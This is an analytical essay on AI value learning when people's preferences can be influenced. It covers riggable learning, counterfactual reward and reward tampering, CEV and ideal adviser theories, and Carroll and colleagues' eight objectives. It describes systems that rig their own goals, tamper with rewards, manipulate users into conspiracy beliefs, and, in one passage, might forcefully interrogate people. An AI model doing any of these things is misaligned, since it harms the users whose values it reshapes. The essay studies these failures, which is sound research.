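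The counterpart can give the agent a goal that nobody in the family has in mind. For the child who thinks all four combinations equally likely, in the world where both parents would say "banker", it uses one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The counterpart also leads to the same best behaviour as the original process, so the chess agent would still lose on purpose under its counterpart. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from changing its goal, but that goal may still be bad.

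Riggability is a property of the learning process and doesn't depend on the agent's motives. Repeated retraining is riggable because what a dinner app learns depends on what it has served, even though no retraining step exploits this. The process is still riggable if it reaches a stable point. A child who keeps asking the same parent will keep hearing the same answer, but the answer will be "banker" if the child asks the mother and "doctor" if the child asks the father.

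### The counterfactual construction

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent that must maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it must instead maximise the reward that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, it can put a note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

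To apply this in general, the developer fixes a reference policy π. For each possible world, the agent works out which histories π would have produced there and which reward functions the original process would have learned from them:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h).

The agent can then take any action without changing what people would have said under π. Its observations help it infer which world it is in, and so what they would have said.

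For the dinner app, π might be a month of balanced menus with no match scores. If the household would rate curry at 3 after that month, the app's goal uses that 3 no matter how much curry the app actually serves, so raising the household's actual rating would not help the app meet its goal.

### The parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a simulated four-by-three grid. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money earns 10 points under the banker's reward, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor's, and each move subtracts 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right.

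The reference policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent always pursues the career she would name. The ordinary agent accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The researchers trained both agents by trial and error, running each set-up 1,000 times. The table gives the rewards for the learned policies, first by each agent's own measure and then by the mother's answer.

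| What the parents would say | Agent | Learned behaviour | By its own count | By the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ordinary | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| | Counterfactual | Goes straight to the money | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ordinary | Goes straight to the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| | Counterfactual | Goes straight to the stethoscope | 0.9 | 0.9 |
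| All four combinations equally likely | Ordinary | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| | Counterfactual | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | Both | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The ordinary agent behaves most oddly when both parents would say "doctor". It knows what they would say, so it avoids them. Until it asks, the money is worth half of 10 points, but after asking it could earn at most 1 point, for the stethoscope. In the first case it instead walks to the mother for an answer it already knows, because only hearing the answer changes its reward function.

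The last column favours the counterfactual agent by design, because the researchers define the right career as the one its reference policy would reveal. By almost any standard, the ordinary agent is wrong to refuse to ask, but its preference for the nearer parent is a fault only if the mother is the one to trust.

### What has to stay the same

The agents in this gridworld know how likely each parent is to give each answer, but a real system would have to learn how people respond. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) explains what that requires.

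In their example, a robot pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the robot's reward function initially favours rocks. The user corrects the reward function if the robot comes by, and the robot can also alter it by standing on certain squares. An ordinary robot makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects everything. A counterfactual robot has a reference policy of going to the user and staying there. Once it has learned how the user makes corrections, it predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds if it had followed that policy, and collects them.

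The prediction is sound if the user's way of making corrections is stable, the robot can learn it, and it works the same way in the actual world as under the reference policy. A dinner app could easily violate the last condition. After a year of chilli, a household may react to a balanced menu differently from a household that never had the app. An app that studied only its regular users would then wrongly predict how people would have judged the menu without it.

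Everitt and colleagues compare counterfactual learning with direct learning, in which the agent treats the user's true reward as a hidden quantity and infers it from what the user does. Nobody observes the true reward, so the developer has to assume how it affects behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of data can replace that assumption. A counterfactual learner only has to predict what people would have said without the system, which an experiment can in principle check. However, it treats their answers as correct, even when they would have been mistaken.

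The construction also leaves the agent with a reason to learn more about what people would have said. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate someone to get this information.

### Who chooses the reference policy?

Nothing in the construction favours one parent over the other. If the reference policy in the gridworld were to ask the father, medicine would be the right career in the first case. The counterfactual agent would go straight to the stethoscope and score 0.9 points, and the ordinary agent would score −0.5 instead of 9.5 for going to the mother and the money.

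Everitt and colleagues suggest a policy that influences the user as little as possible, but developers may not agree on which one that is. A random feed, for instance, pulls people toward whatever is most common in the catalogue. The company could also serve its own interests by picking a reference menu of its most profitable dishes, and the household's counterfactual ratings would then reflect a month of eating them. Although the app couldn't rig its own goal, the company would have rigged it beforehand, much as the child does by picking a parent.

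One safeguard would be to have someone who doesn't profit from the answer choose the policy and publish it before training. Another would be to compare several policies. Suppose households would rate stew 4.0 and curry 3.0 after a month of balanced menus, 3.9 and 3.4 after a month of choosing from the full list, and 4.1 and 2.8 with no app. Stew rates higher each time, so the choice of policy hardly matters. If the order changed between policies, the company would know that households' preferences depend on how they are introduced to the dishes, and it could offer both without promoting either.

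Armstrong and colleagues warn that people can't easily replace a badly chosen reference policy later. If people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent could influence the modification. Developers would therefore have to settle many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues propose avoiding this problem with an agent that plans as if its learning process will never change. Such an agent has no reason to resist or cause a change, so people can still replace a reference policy that turns out badly.

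### Estimating a judgment that nobody gave

The dinner app that displayed a 75% match for chilli dishes, and whose household liked 75% of them, shows what an estimate involves. If the company knows that the strength of the app's influence, ε, is 0.2, it can subtract ε times the displayed score's distance from 50%:

0.75 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.70.

If it wrongly assumes that ε is 0.1, it gets 72.5%, and if it assumes 0.4, it gets 65%. The ratings at the stable point fit all three values of ε equally well, because every household sees the same score. To measure ε, the company has to vary the score. It could show a random half of its new households a score of 50% for every dish, and it would find that they like 70% of the chilli dishes.

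The test needs new households because the app may already have changed the existing ones, as X's algorithmic feed seems to have changed its users. The company could instead randomly put some applicants on a waiting list and have them rate a fixed set of dishes. Comparing its users with people who never wanted the app would be less reliable, since the two groups probably differ in other ways.

The company can also use the waiting list to check a prediction. If a model built from users' data predicts that unexposed households would like 70% of the chilli dishes, the company can ask 500 such households to judge one dish each. The margin of error would be about four percentage points, barely enough to tell 70% from 75%.

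Even a perfect check of this kind measures only averages. An average of 70% could mean that every household likes seven chilli dishes in ten, or that seven households in ten like all of them and the rest like none. The app has to choose dinner for one particular household, and nobody can observe that household both with and without the app at the same time. Ratings from before it joined and data from similar households would narrow the range of possibilities, but some guesswork would remain.

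Unexposed people also become harder to find as a system spreads. A household on the waiting list may eat with friends who use the app, or shop at a supermarket that now stocks more chillies because of the app. The comparison would then measure the effect of a household's own use but miss the effect that everyone shares.

### Things people haven't tried

Someone who has never eaten Sichuan food can rate a photograph of it, but the rating is weak evidence of whether they would enjoy the food. Anchoring the app to such ratings would keep it from exploiting the household's ignorance, but would also make that ignorance part of its goal. The problem is more serious for the malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who were content before anyone told them about their condition.

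Everitt and colleagues describe a related fault, in which a counterfactual learner may ignore a user's correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the reference policy. Suppose the app serves a household satay and a child turns out to be allergic to peanuts. The household now rates satay at 1. If the reference menu never included satay, the household would have rated it 4 based on the description, and a strictly anchored app would keep using the 4.

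If the app holds fixed the household's aims, such as keeping the child healthy, rather than their ratings of dishes, it can combine the old aim with the new fact and stop serving satay. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of a person about to drink a glass of bleach. An accurate model of the person predicts that they will drink it. If an AI could separate what the person values from what they believe, it could replace the false belief, run the model again and conclude that they want water.

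Nobody can yet make such a separation for real people. A company could partly achieve it with a reference policy that informs people, such as one that lets households taste unfamiliar dishes without seeing a score. But the more the policy informs them, the more the question shifts from what they would have said without the system to what they would say if they understood.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

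*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) took this idea much further and made it a goal for a superintelligent AI. It begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his "volition" is B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

For humanity as a whole, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It also includes how we would have developed together, and it counts only so far as people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can become unreliable:

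- Spread is unpredictability, as when someone might or might not want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if offered it and complain if not.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Fred's wish for box B is only a short distance from his current wishes, since he would agree as soon as he looked inside. Yudkowsky also imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and is asked how to program one. Fred would need years of education to answer, and his present self might not recognise the person he had become.

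Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to require much stronger evidence to steer people toward something than to prevent it. If our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might justify protecting cheesecakes but not filling everyone's life with them. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

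CEV addresses ignorance directly, because it asks people who know what the choice involves. It also lets their own wishes govern the extrapolation, which takes some of the choice of baseline away from the developer, although a developer still has to write the first version of the procedure. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, and critics doubt that human values would converge. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler, 2016) raises the same question about idealised advisers in moral philosophy. If they can still rank the options differently, someone needs a rule for combining their rankings.

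### Advisers who know what every life is like

Philosophers had already developed a similar idea, usually to explain what it means for something to be good for a person. According to ideal adviser theories, what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed version of that person would want for them. This is appealing because people's actual wants can mislead them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Loeb (1995) traces such theories to the intuitions that a person's good must be connected to what moves them and that informed motives are better than uninformed ones.

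Such an adviser could also recommend curry tonight to a household that has come to love it and still think the app should never have cultivated that taste.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) nevertheless calls the approach unworkable. Part of the problem is that the adviser may need to know what living a life is like, as well as the facts about it. For example, someone who has eaten chilli for years finds lentil soup bland, and someone who has eaten lentil soup for years finds chilli painful. An adviser who tried both lives would judge the second with tastes formed by the first. Wiping the adviser's memory in between would avoid this, but then the adviser couldn't compare the two lives.

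In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of all the lives a person might lead, and doubts that it provides a single point of view from which to judge them. What people find in a life depends on their character, and no one can have the character of both a recluse and a party-goer at once. Sobel worries about the adviser's superhuman knowledge. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he argues that the limits the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". An adviser used to perfection might conclude that an ordinary human life isn't worth living.

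The commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* replies to most of this. An AI wouldn't need to put a person through every life, since it could use a model of the person that forgets nothing. If different idealised versions of someone disagreed, they could form a kind of parliament. The model should judge possible lives by the person's present values. Becoming addicted to heroin would make someone approve of taking it, but that is no reason to give them the drug.

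The heroin case exposes a conflict between wanting an anchor to have experienced what it judges and wanting it to be independent of the system. If the adviser has to live with the curry app to judge it fairly, the app will have changed the adviser, and a counterfactual anchor was supposed to exclude that influence. If the adviser keeps the household's original tastes and only reads about the curry, the app can't have influenced it, but the adviser may underrate a pleasure it has never had. Both advisers have a claim to be well informed, and they could disagree about whether the app did the household any good.

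### What anyone could check

The idealisation is easy to test when it adds only a little to what people know, because a researcher can supply the missing fact. Fred, for example, can open the boxes. A company might predict that households would avoid a dish if they knew how salty it was. It can test this by telling a random group of unexposed households and counting their choices.

At a medium distance, people would need to be educated before they could confirm the prediction, and that education would itself strongly influence their judgment. Two accurate nutrition courses might emphasise different things and lead people to different verdicts. In choosing a syllabus, the company would therefore be choosing a reference policy again.

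We cannot test an extrapolated judgment that is very far from people's current judgment. Yudkowsky's future selves may want things that we find incomprehensible, and an AI that had extrapolated them correctly would look the same to us as one that had made an error. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) argues that a fully informed self could reasonably want its ordinary counterpart to want only what it could reliably convey. This suggests that a value learner should act on an idealised judgment only if the person could come to share it through an explanation they can follow.

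Yudkowsky thinks we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protests. He exempts a superintelligent AI from this rule because he thinks different precautions apply to it. But a company that deploys a dinner app is in the same position as the politician, so the rule applies to it.

### When the anchor goes out of date

People's values change for reasons that have nothing to do with the system, so a judgment from before they used it may no longer suit them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how much an assistant that clings to the past can hold its user back. Their model has three quantities: the user's values V, the assistant's estimate of them M, and the values E that would serve the user best in the society of the moment. These change according to

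dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user toward its estimate, w is how fast the user learns from society, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. If society changes at a constant speed, the user ends up (α + λ)/(λw) time steps behind it. The table uses their formulas with λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the defaults in their simulations.

| Strength of the pull (α) | User's lag behind society | Assistant's lag behind society | Assistant's lag behind the user |
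|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 30 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 50 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 130 steps | 10 steps |

The last column never changes. In the model, people decide whether to rely on an assistant based on how well it matches their present values. A user who is 120 steps behind therefore gets no more warning than one who is 40 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

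The assistant in this model learns from a running average of the user's past values, not from a counterfactual judgment, but the same equations can represent two kinds of anchor. If the assistant uses the judgment people gave before they had it and never updates, then with α = 0.1 the user moves at only a third of society's speed and falls further behind indefinitely. If it instead uses the judgment that uninfluenced people would give today, the anchor moves as those people keep learning from society, and the user's lag is 20 steps, the same as with no assistant.

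A company should therefore keep asking new unexposed people instead of relying on old answers. This gets harder if the system also changes society. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, when institutions respond to what people value, assistants that hold their users back also slow the institutions. With the default parameter values and institutions that respond as fast as users learn, society changes at a third of the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, compared with half if the assistants had no pull on their users. People without an assistant would live in that slower society too, so their answers wouldn't show what people would think in a world without assistants.

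The model treats every lag as a loss because it defines a user's success as closeness to E. A person who resists a harmful fashion would therefore score badly. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no ethical claims and that resistance is sometimes a moral necessity. Their results come from equations and simulations without data from real users, so they can't show how quickly a real anchor would expire.

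They suggest weakening the assistant's pull and speeding up its learning whenever the user's values are far from what society requires. Someone would first have to measure that distance, which means deciding which values society requires. Faster learning has another drawback outside the model, where an assistant can influence people in more ways than by pulling them toward their past values. At λ = 1, the assistant adopts whatever its user valued at the last step, including anything it has taught them to value, so the anchored method becomes repeated retraining again.

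## Eight objectives for an assistant whose user's preferences change

Neither a person's old judgments nor their latest ones are a safe guide for a system that influences them, so the developer has to decide which version of the person should judge the system. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways of deciding and conclude that each one either can reward influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical.

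### A reward function that can change

Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores every step. In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the reward function R_θ has a parameter θ that can change along with the state s:

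T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t).

T gives the probability of the next state and the next θ after action a_t. Here θ describes the person, not a model. It covers everything in the person's mind that affects how they rate a step, including preferences, beliefs and moods.

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state of mind. Bob rates the same step in opposite ways depending on which state he is in.

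| What the system does | Rating by the natural Bob | Rating by the converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Bob's ratings in each state also cover what he sees in the other state. The natural Bob wouldn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he came to believe them, and the converted Bob would want to see them even if he stopped believing them. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, so Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

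A developer could make θ part of the state and go back to a single reward function. But someone would still have to decide which version of Bob's preferences sets the reward at each step.

### Three verdicts on the same plan

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. The table adds up the ratings for two plans.

| Plan | Rated by Bob as he is at each step | Rated by the final Bob | Rated by the initial Bob |
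|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing three times | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Show conspiracy theories three times | 100 | 300 | −300 |

A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each moment will convert him. The first showing scores −100, but the next two score 100 each. With only two steps, converting him would total 0 and doing nothing would total 20, so the system would not convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions, where the change from one to the other is irreversible. If influencing the person raises their long-run average rating, it becomes the best policy once the system plans far enough ahead.

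A system that maximises the final Bob's rating converts him even if it acts only once, because the converted Bob gives that step 100 points, whereas the natural Bob would give inaction only 10.

Using the initial Bob's ratings protects him in this case. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his reward function, the totals become 300 for showing him conspiracy theories and −300 for doing nothing. If he later lost his belief by chance, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

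### The eight objectives

Three more examples help compare the objectives. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it (an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit). A news reader enjoys clickbait at first but then loses trust in the recommendations. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her, but once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. The table shows the best policy under each objective if everyone starts in their natural state.

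| Objective | Who rates each step | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at that step | Converts him | Does nothing | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudges her |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Converts him | Encourages poetry until the last step | News | Nudges her |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Does nothing | Encourages poetry | Clickbait | Does nothing |
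| Natural shifts reward | The self that would exist at that step without the system | Does nothing | Encourages poetry | Clickbait | Does nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at that step, but the system may not change how the selves develop | Does nothing | Does nothing | News | Does nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for the next step only | Does nothing | Encourages poetry | Clickbait | Does nothing |
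| Privileged reward | One self chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each with a veto | Does nothing | Does nothing | News | Does nothing |

**Real-time reward** resembles the goal of recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. Adding up ratings from different selves assumes that they all use the same scale. Suppose one self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and influence brings about a more generous self who rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction. But over three steps, influencing the person twice and then stopping gives the highest total, 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for doing nothing. If either self rated all three steps, this plan would score 10 points less than inaction.

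A common scale also gives both versions of Bob a reason to exaggerate their ratings. If the natural Bob rated the first showing at −171, converting him would earn only 29 points over three steps, so the system would leave him alone. The converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to reverse the result.

A plausible reason to use **final reward** is that people often understand an experience better afterwards. Carroll and colleagues compare it to standard RLHF, in which annotators rate an answer after reading it, so anything in the answer that wins them over, including flattery, raises the rating. Final reward is the most permissive of the eight objectives because it gives no weight to the user's earlier objections.

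Under the **initial reward** objective, a developer learns someone's reward function once and then trains a system to maximise it over a long period. If a therapy chatbot's user endorses unhealthy habits of thought at the start, the chatbot will encourage those habits even if the user would later have questioned them. The objective can also lead a system to change the user's preferences. Derek initially wants to be a poet, so the system turns him into one who rates every further step of that life at −10.

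**Natural shifts reward** replaces the initial self with the selves the person would have become without the system, weighted by how likely each one is:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

This is the second reference point from Carroll's recommender simulations. It allows for ordinary growth, but Derek would stay ambitious if left to himself, so the system still makes him a poet. The objective also gives the system no credit for helping people develop in better ways than they would on their own.

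**Constrained real-time reward** has the system maximise real-time reward using only policies that leave every possible path of θ exactly as likely as under inaction. This rules out any influence on θ, including that of a tutor or therapist whose purpose is to change how someone thinks.

**Myopic reward** counts only the next step. It leaves the natural Bob alone but keeps a converted Bob converted, and it serves clickbait because the loss of trust comes later. A longer horizon would include that loss, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring the idea. But it also gives a system time to gain reward from other kinds of influence, such as forming addictive habits. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, influence is advantageous with horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not with shorter or longer ones.

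**Privileged reward** uses the preferences of one self as the correct standard, possibly an idealised self, as in coherent extrapolated volition. This objective is sound if the developer chooses the self well, but it includes no method for choosing. If the developer chose Derek's ambitious self, the assistant would still make him a poet.

**ParetoUD** (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It admits a policy π only if every self that the system could bring about expects at least as much total reward from it as from inaction:

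EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ.

Among these policies, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the present Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. ParetoUD then lets the system encourage either career, although the future cook and the future teacher would disagree about which is better.

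### Do the examples support the conclusion?

Carroll and colleagues marked each objective's behaviour in five examples as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, and acknowledge that readers may disagree. The fifth example is an assistant that can get someone to drink more water by making them anxious about dehydration. Real-time, final, initial, natural shifts and myopic reward each have undesirable behaviour in at least one example. Privileged reward does too, if the developer picks the wrong self.

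The constrained objective and ParetoUD receive no marks. The complaint against them is that they are too cautious, but doing nothing is an acceptable result in most of these examples, so the marks can't reflect what is lost by being too cautious.

Taylor's case shows a drawback of the constrained objective. Encouraging a career changes who Taylor becomes, so over several steps the constraint would rule it out. Taylor would then stay stuck, although every one of Taylor's selves would rather move on. ParetoUD handles this case well, so the objection to ParetoUD needs a different example.

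Suppose the system could also show Bob fact checks, which the natural Bob would welcome and the converted Bob would rate slightly below doing nothing. ParetoUD rules out the fact checks, even if Bob has never seen a conspiracy theory, because the system could convert him. A self that only manipulation could produce can therefore veto useful fact checks. The developer could restrict the veto to selves that would arise without the system, but then Diana's energised self could not veto or approve the nudges.

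Inaction is never vetoed, but it still fails ParetoUD if another permitted policy is better for some self and worse for none, as in Taylor's case. This contradicts Kanwal and Tran's further claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, which would make the criterion trivial. Their expectation that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice is more convincing, since one of many possible selves will probably object to almost any action.

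One invented example can show that an objective isn't right everywhere, but not that it would fail in a particular product, and eight objectives don't exhaust the possibilities. Carroll and colleagues have a more general argument, which relies on Diana's example having exactly the same numbers as Bob's. The tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10, and the energised Diana rates them at 100 and −100. A system that uses only these numbers must convert Bob if it nudges Diana. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might be glad if it got Diana off the couch.

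This argument works only because the model leaves out how the two people change. Bob ends up believing conspiracy theories, while Diana gets some exercise. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that developers could include every relevant fact in practice. The argument is strong against a universal rule based on ratings alone, but much weaker against one that also considers how the change came about, such as Ammann's test of whether people can control and correct changes in their own values.

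### Which self should judge?

According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit considered whether someone could evaluate their life as a whole, without regard to time, and concluded that this is impossible in practice because every evaluation is made at some moment in that life. Later philosophers have proposed ways of dealing with this problem, and Bob's numbers give a simple test of them.

L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Bob's conversion passes this test, since the converted Bob would approve of it. Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgment, and asks for approval both before and after. Requiring both protects Bob, but it also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana, since her tired self objects. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's condition to policies with many steps.

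Pettigrew proposes that people make their own decisions using a weighted average of the values of their past, present and anticipated future selves, an idea that Tomašev and colleagues also discuss. If the two Bobs have equal weight, doing nothing averages −45 per step and showing conspiracy theories averages 0, so the system converts him. This happens because the converted Bob prefers the conspiracy theories by 200 points, while the natural Bob prefers doing nothing by only 110. The natural Bob would need about 65% of the weight to prevent the conversion. The system might also abandon a plan halfway if it reconsidered the weights after every step.

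Always favoring past preferences has a drawback too. In Tomašev and colleagues' simulations, stronger anchoring to people's historical preferences consistently lowered the population's utility, though the simulations count every lag behind society as a loss.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at why people's moral preferences change. If people were still working out what they thought when they first answered, their later answers may be better evidence of what they value. If they changed their answers because they didn't consider all the information in front of them, a developer might reasonably ignore the change. On this approach, neither the earlier nor the later preferences automatically take priority. But the developer has to know what caused the change, and according to the paper, researchers still need methods for finding out.

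Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence also require the choice. Their endorsement test favors the final self. An influence budget that allowed the trainer to change Diana would allow the same amount of change in Bob, unless the developer set different budgets for the two.

### Two stable policies for Bob

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends performative stability to systems that act step by step. A policy is stable if it is still the best policy after any changes it causes in the environment, including changes in the reward function.

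Bob's example has two stable policies. If the system does nothing, Bob stays in his natural state and will tell developers who ask that doing nothing is best. If it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, he will tell them he wants to see more. In each case, retraining on his ratings returns the policy already in use. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about lock-in, which regular retraining may not undo because the person may ask to stay as they are.

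In both cases, the self who judges the policy is the one the policy has produced. Final reward also relies on the influenced self, but it rewards the system for producing a self who is easy to please, whereas retraining on Bob's present ratings does not. If retraining starts from a policy of doing nothing, the system never converts him, because the natural Bob rates conspiracy theories at −100. A system that maximised final reward would convert him at the first opportunity.

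Retraining still allows accidental influence, as when the news reader loses trust in a recommender that trains on the next click. Once Bob has been converted, retraining also keeps him that way.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes stable policies as suboptimal and looks for an algorithm that reaches the policy that earns the highest reward in the environment it creates. Once Bob has responded to the policy, doing nothing earns 10 points per step and conspiracy theories earn 100, so the performatively optimal policy converts him.

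The conditions under which a learner reaches stability are a poor guide to whether people keep their values. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that a regularised form of retraining converges if rewards and transitions respond smoothly to how often the policy takes each action in each state. Bob doesn't respond smoothly, since a single showing reverses his ratings. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how learners can reach stable mixtures of policies without assuming anything about how sensitive the reward is to the policy, so such work can include people whose values a system can overturn.

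Stability can also depend on how quickly influence wears off. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) points out that the basic framework assumes the environment depends only on the current policy. Bob fits this assumption because doing nothing restores him at once. Someone who took months to recover would at first rate a new policy the way the old one had taught them to, and developers who retrained too soon might bring back the old policy. A DR-MDP can represent this delay because the next θ depends on the current one.

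### Retraining that learns to influence

Repeated retraining on ratings of the next step creates no incentive to influence people, but companies often train on longer-term measures. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked each video by how much viewing time it was likely to add to the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a system has the same effect as policy iteration, a standard planning method. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges to the policy that maximises the long-term measure, even though it only picks the video with the highest predicted score at each step.

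With Bob's numbers, this can happen in two rounds. Suppose a system serves many people like him in three-step sessions. Most start in the natural state, and a few already believe in conspiracy theories. The system begins by doing nothing, except for occasional random showings to learn their effects. Each round, it predicts the session's total rating for each possible action, assuming it will follow its current policy afterwards.

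| Round | Predicted total if it first does nothing for a natural user | Predicted total if it first shows a conspiracy theory | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −100 − 100 + 10 = −190 | Shows conspiracy theories only to people who already believe them |
| 2 | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Shows conspiracy theories to everyone from the start of the session |

In round 1, converting someone looks like a bad idea because the current policy would then stop showing them conspiracy theories. But the system also learns to serve people who already believe them. Conversion therefore becomes worthwhile in round 2, since a new convert will now get what they want for the rest of the session. A third round changes nothing, so the policy is stable. It is the same policy that maximising real-time reward would have chosen.

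Real platforms make less accurate predictions, their users also change for other reasons, and they often filter or reorder recommendations to add variety. Carroll and colleagues say that researchers have yet to study how much these differences weaken the effect. They suggest treating the longest period that a retrained recommender's training measure covers as its effective planning horizon. By that standard, if a company retrains its recommender on whether users are still subscribed a year later, the system has an incentive to influence them over that year, even if its code only ranks the next video.
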